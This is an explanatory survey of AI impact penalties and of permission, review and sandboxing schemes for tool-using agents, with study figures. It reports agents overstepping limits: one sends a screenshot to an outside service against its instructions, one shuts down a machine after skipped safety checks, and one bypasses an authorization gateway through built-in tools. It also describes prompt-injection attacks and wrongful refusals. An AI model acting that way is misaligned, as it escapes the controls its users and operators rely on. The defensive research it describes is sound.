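### From changes in the world to changes in ability

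In September 2018 Turner moved to a different measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to reach other goals. In the later, simpler form of the method, the designer chooses n auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could expect to do at goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let Qᵢ(s, ∅) be the same figure if it does nothing at that step. The penalty is:

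(λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The weight λ plays the same role as w in the vase example. The agent is penalized for breaking the vase because that would reduce its ability to achieve any goal that needs an intact vase. It is also penalized for seizing a building full of computers, because that would increase its ability to achieve many goals. If the agent does nothing, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero, so doing nothing is again always permitted, as in a security system. The supervisor has no list of changes to complete. By October 2019, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner had come to oppose any measure of impact based on changes in the world.

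Researchers still use the comparison with inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts a step-by-step version because a comparison with the starting state may penalise changes that the agent did not cause. Comparing with inaction is less reassuring where doing nothing is dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway.

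λ is also hard to choose, since a weight that is too low permits the damage and one that is too high stops useful work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures need observable states, and such agents can work in settings that nobody can observe in full. The options the method protects are also the agent's own, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, so an agent might keep all of them open while closing off someone else's.

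Turner later withdrew a more basic assumption, that a reward specifies an agent's goal. He calls this a misconception in a note added to the whitelisting post. In his later view, rewards during training strengthen some of a system's tendencies and weaken others. An agent trained with the whitelist penalty may therefore learn to walk around vases without learning to avoid unlisted changes in general. Unlike the reference monitor in a security system, a penalty used only in training does not check what the agent does afterwards. The correction also weakens the prediction of stasis, which assumes that the agent sets out to minimise its penalty. However, the SafeLife agents did learn to destroy new growth.

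Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied allowlisting to an agent's internal workings. His list of principles for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, appears in a work of fiction about building a limited AI. One principle is that any boundary within the system or in the outside world should work by "ruling things in" rather than ruling things out. Another is that the system should learn only what it needs for its task, so an AI built to design a molecular tool would have no general permission to study its operators' psychology. The allowlist here would contain subjects the AI may think about, and if a subject were wrongly left off, the AI would lack knowledge it turned out to need. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to implement the principles, and one reader objected that his list was at the wrong level of abstraction for designing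 such a system or thinking about it.

Researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by language-model agents by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One such test, ToolEmu, replaces an agent's real tools with a simulation, so risky actions do no damage. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests the same trade-off as the vase example. Its agents can avoid killing animals only by using extra fuel, and their instructions never mention the harm.

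## Permission rules for AI agents

Unlike Turner's whitelist, the permission rules for today's AI agents apply to requests, so they give an agent no reason to be clingy. In these agents, a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command or use an outside service, for example to delete a file or send a payment.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the usual arrangement for agents that run commands on a computer. The agent's software first compares each command with a denylist and refuses any match. It then tries an allowlist and runs any match at once. Anything left goes to a reviewer, usually the user but sometimes a second model. With D for the denylist and L for the allowlist, the rule for a request r is:

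- If r ∈ D, refuse it.
- If r ∉ D and r ∈ L, permit it.
- If r is on neither list, ask.

Because the denylist comes first, a user can allow a family of commands and still forbid one of them, much as a Multics owner could admit a project and exclude one member.

The default is therefore "ask" rather than deny or permit, and its effect depends on the reviewer. For requests on neither list, default deny refuses all of them, harmful or harmless, and default permit refuses none. An ideal reviewer would refuse only the harmful ones, which neither default can do. If the reviewer approves everything, "ask" has the same effect as default permit.

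That would leave the denylist as the only barrier. Chen and Lin found that 69.0 to 98.6% of 1,709 published denylists did not fully block what their writers intended.

### Does asking a person work as a refusal?

People who are often asked for permission tend to grant it without looking, a habit researchers call approval fatigue. As evidence, Chen and Lin cite a figure that users accept 93% of requests. It comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent. The article does not state how many users or requests the figure covers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a higher figure of 97%.

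A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve all 97. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval.

To estimate m, Anthropic tested whether reviewers would refuse a request that they should refuse. It paid 1,053 testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, which puts m at about 0.14. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as approval fatigue would predict. m may be higher in ordinary use, because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their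 own projects and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

Developers' reports also suggest that many approvals get little attention. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

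Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible, since respondents were most likely to skip close review for internet access and connected tools (36%) and least likely to skip it for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

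For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that permission decisions depend on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. They warn that someone who keeps approving an action may be tired or short of time, so a permission system should not treat those approvals as a lasting preference.

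Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, or used a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of those using the command-line version had written their own allowlist entry for shell commands. Of these entries, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, which can run almost any program.

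### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic responded by having a model review actions instead of a person. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder still run without review. The model reviews most other actions. When auto mode starts, it suspends any allowlist entry broad enough to allow arbitrary programs.

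The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. This means the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and an attacker cannot reach the reviewer through prompt injection (hiding instructions for the agent in a web page or file). When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

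In the study with paid testers, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the model wrongly refused 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

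By these figures, a second model is a much better reviewer than a hurried person, though Anthropic still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

### Sapien, a design that denies by default

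Google's Sapien system (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a policy for each task before the agent starts work. The model receives only the user's request and the documentation for the available tools, so an attacker cannot use emails or web pages to influence the policy.

If a user writes "Pay my Acme invoice," an allowlist of tool names would permit the tools that read invoices and send payments, so the agent could pay any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, and then allows a payment only to Acme and only for an amount that the invoices support. Sapien tracks the agent's progress and checks every tool call against the steps allowed next. It refuses any call that does not fit and tells the agent which condition failed. It does not prompt the user, which avoids prompt fatigue.

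Some policies can't be written in full until the agent has more information. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on an online to-do list, the first policy permits only fetching that page, and the model writes the rest after the page is fetched. Some conditions require judgement, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien puts these to a model as narrow yes-or-no questions. An attacker might trick that model, but the fixed rules about tools and recipients would still apply.

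Tests of such defences usually plant hidden instructions and count how often the agent obeys them, so the results depend on both the policy and the agent's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy would permit any series of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They used two task collections: AgentDojo, with 97 short tasks and 949 attacks, and Toolathlon, with 108 longer tasks and 212 attacks.

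On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93 to 95% of the attacks, depending on the model, while an allowlist of tool names written for each task ruled out 83 to 87%. On the full set of Toolathlon attacks, which misuse tools that the task needs, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the allowlist 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a permitted action. For example, an agent with permission to write up interview feedback could change a rejection into a recommendation to hire.

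Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On a sample of the longer tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

Sapien also refused 233 calls on the 108 longer tasks when no attacker was present, and the agent recovered from 84% of these refusals within one retry. Refusals were rarer on the short tasks but did more damage, because they often blocked the one action the user had asked for. The agent made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 refusals. Some policies failed on small details, such as requiring "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Writing and checking policies also took time, so an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

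### What tighter lists cost

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the permission decision on a separate machine. The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, which confirms which user made the latest request and looks up what that user's role permits. By default, the gateway refuses any tool missing from the policy. The agent cannot read or change the policy. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway refused one legitimate first-time payment and blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, though seven calls are too few to establish a reliable blocking rate.

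The tests also showed a clear failure of complete mediation. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured the drawbacks of each extra restriction. As in Sapien, a model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task should need. It may also restrict details, such as the recipient of a message, and set the order of the steps. Shavit applied these plans to recorded AgentDojo runs. The full set of checks reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks.

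Some of the flagged calls only looked up the user's own data. Shavit therefore tried exempting such lookups, and also counted attack success at the first call that could do damage:

| Checks applied | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Allowlist of tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools, details and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
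| Tools and details, with lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The simple allowlist provides most of the protection. Adding the other checks stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks that the system blocks. Exempting lookups and dropping the rules about order lower that share to 8.8% but let through slightly more attacks than the full set of checks.

These figures come from replayed records of a 2024 model, and Shavit assumed that an agent would not find a way around a refusal. A newer model with no defence followed the hidden instructions in none of Shavit's 20 runs. The benefit for current agents may therefore be smaller, at least against this kind of attack, but a plan that leaves out a necessary tool will still block legitimate work.

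A low rate of successful attacks is a poor measure of a defence on its own, because an agent that can do nothing also scores well. *MetaPermit* (2026) therefore counts the cases in which the agent stays secure and completes the user's task. In one test in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a second guard prevented one wrongful approval but also blocked 171 lawful requests. The paper warns that users who face repeated wrongful refusals may switch the guard off or grant broader permissions, as administrators did when software blocked their colleagues' access.

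### Who should write the list?

Users can write rules in advance for what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves, and others had a model review the actions. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

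The group that wrote its own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not reliably reduce the total time people spent once Yan included the time needed to write the rules.

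Yan's participants may have had good reason to avoid firm rules, because whether an action should be allowed often depends on the task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a general assistant that can send money. A fixed list that allows payments exposes the user to theft even when the agent is only summarising an inbox, while a list that excludes them prevents a legitimate refund. They therefore argue for having a model write a new list for each task. This works less well for vague requests such as "Handle my inbox", which give the model so little detail that the policy has to be broad.

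A wider objection is that any strict list removes the flexibility that makes agents useful, since they are valued partly for finding steps that nobody planned. The Sapien tests only partly support this. On the longer tasks, agents with a simple allowlist completed fewer tasks than agents with Sapien's more detailed policies. The model that wrote the simple lists often left out a sensitive tool because including it would have permitted every use of it, whereas Sapien's policies could allow the tool for one purpose. Narrow entries can therefore leave an agent with more freedom than broad ones. This requires the tools to be narrow too, because no practical check on the details of a call can contain a tool that runs any program it receives.

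A third option is for the operator to restrict the agent's environment. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, argues for this based on Microsoft's experience with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In one early incident, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and sent the image there. No attacker was involved, and the agent's instructions prohibited sending data out, but the network allowed it.

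Microsoft now runs the agent's code and tools in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent can install and run any software. The machine's network blocks outgoing traffic by default, and the agent cannot change that rule. Microsoft also keeps real passwords and access keys outside the machine, because even with an allowlist of destinations, an agent could send a stolen password to an allowed service that it needs for its work, such as GitHub. The agent gets a substitute that works for a single operation at a single destination, and a proxy outside the machine swaps it for the real one.

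Mehta rejects requiring approval for every step, because a person who has to approve everything is still running the system "one click at a time". When the article appeared, though, Microsoft's production rule let the agent read freely, required a person's approval for changes and blocked deletions. Microsoft was building a guard that would weigh the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes through. The account is the company's own and gives no rates of harm or wrongful refusal.

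A restricted environment also cannot prevent an agent from making mistakes with permitted actions. In another incident, the agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which doing so had been safe.

Operators must also choose the strict settings. An undated page of Microsoft's documentation recommends a tightly controlled network for production use but lists "Unrestricted" as the default. Microsoft may have changed this since. An operator who didn't change that setting would have had default permit for outgoing traffic.

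The three kinds of list can work together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats authority as a series of layers, from the user through the operator and the agent to the tools. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools a particular user has no right to use. If a request must appear on the operator's list, the user's list and the list for the task, each list can remove permissions but none can add any. Wrongful refusals then accumulate. If each list independently refuses 5% of legitimate requests, the three together refuse about 14%.
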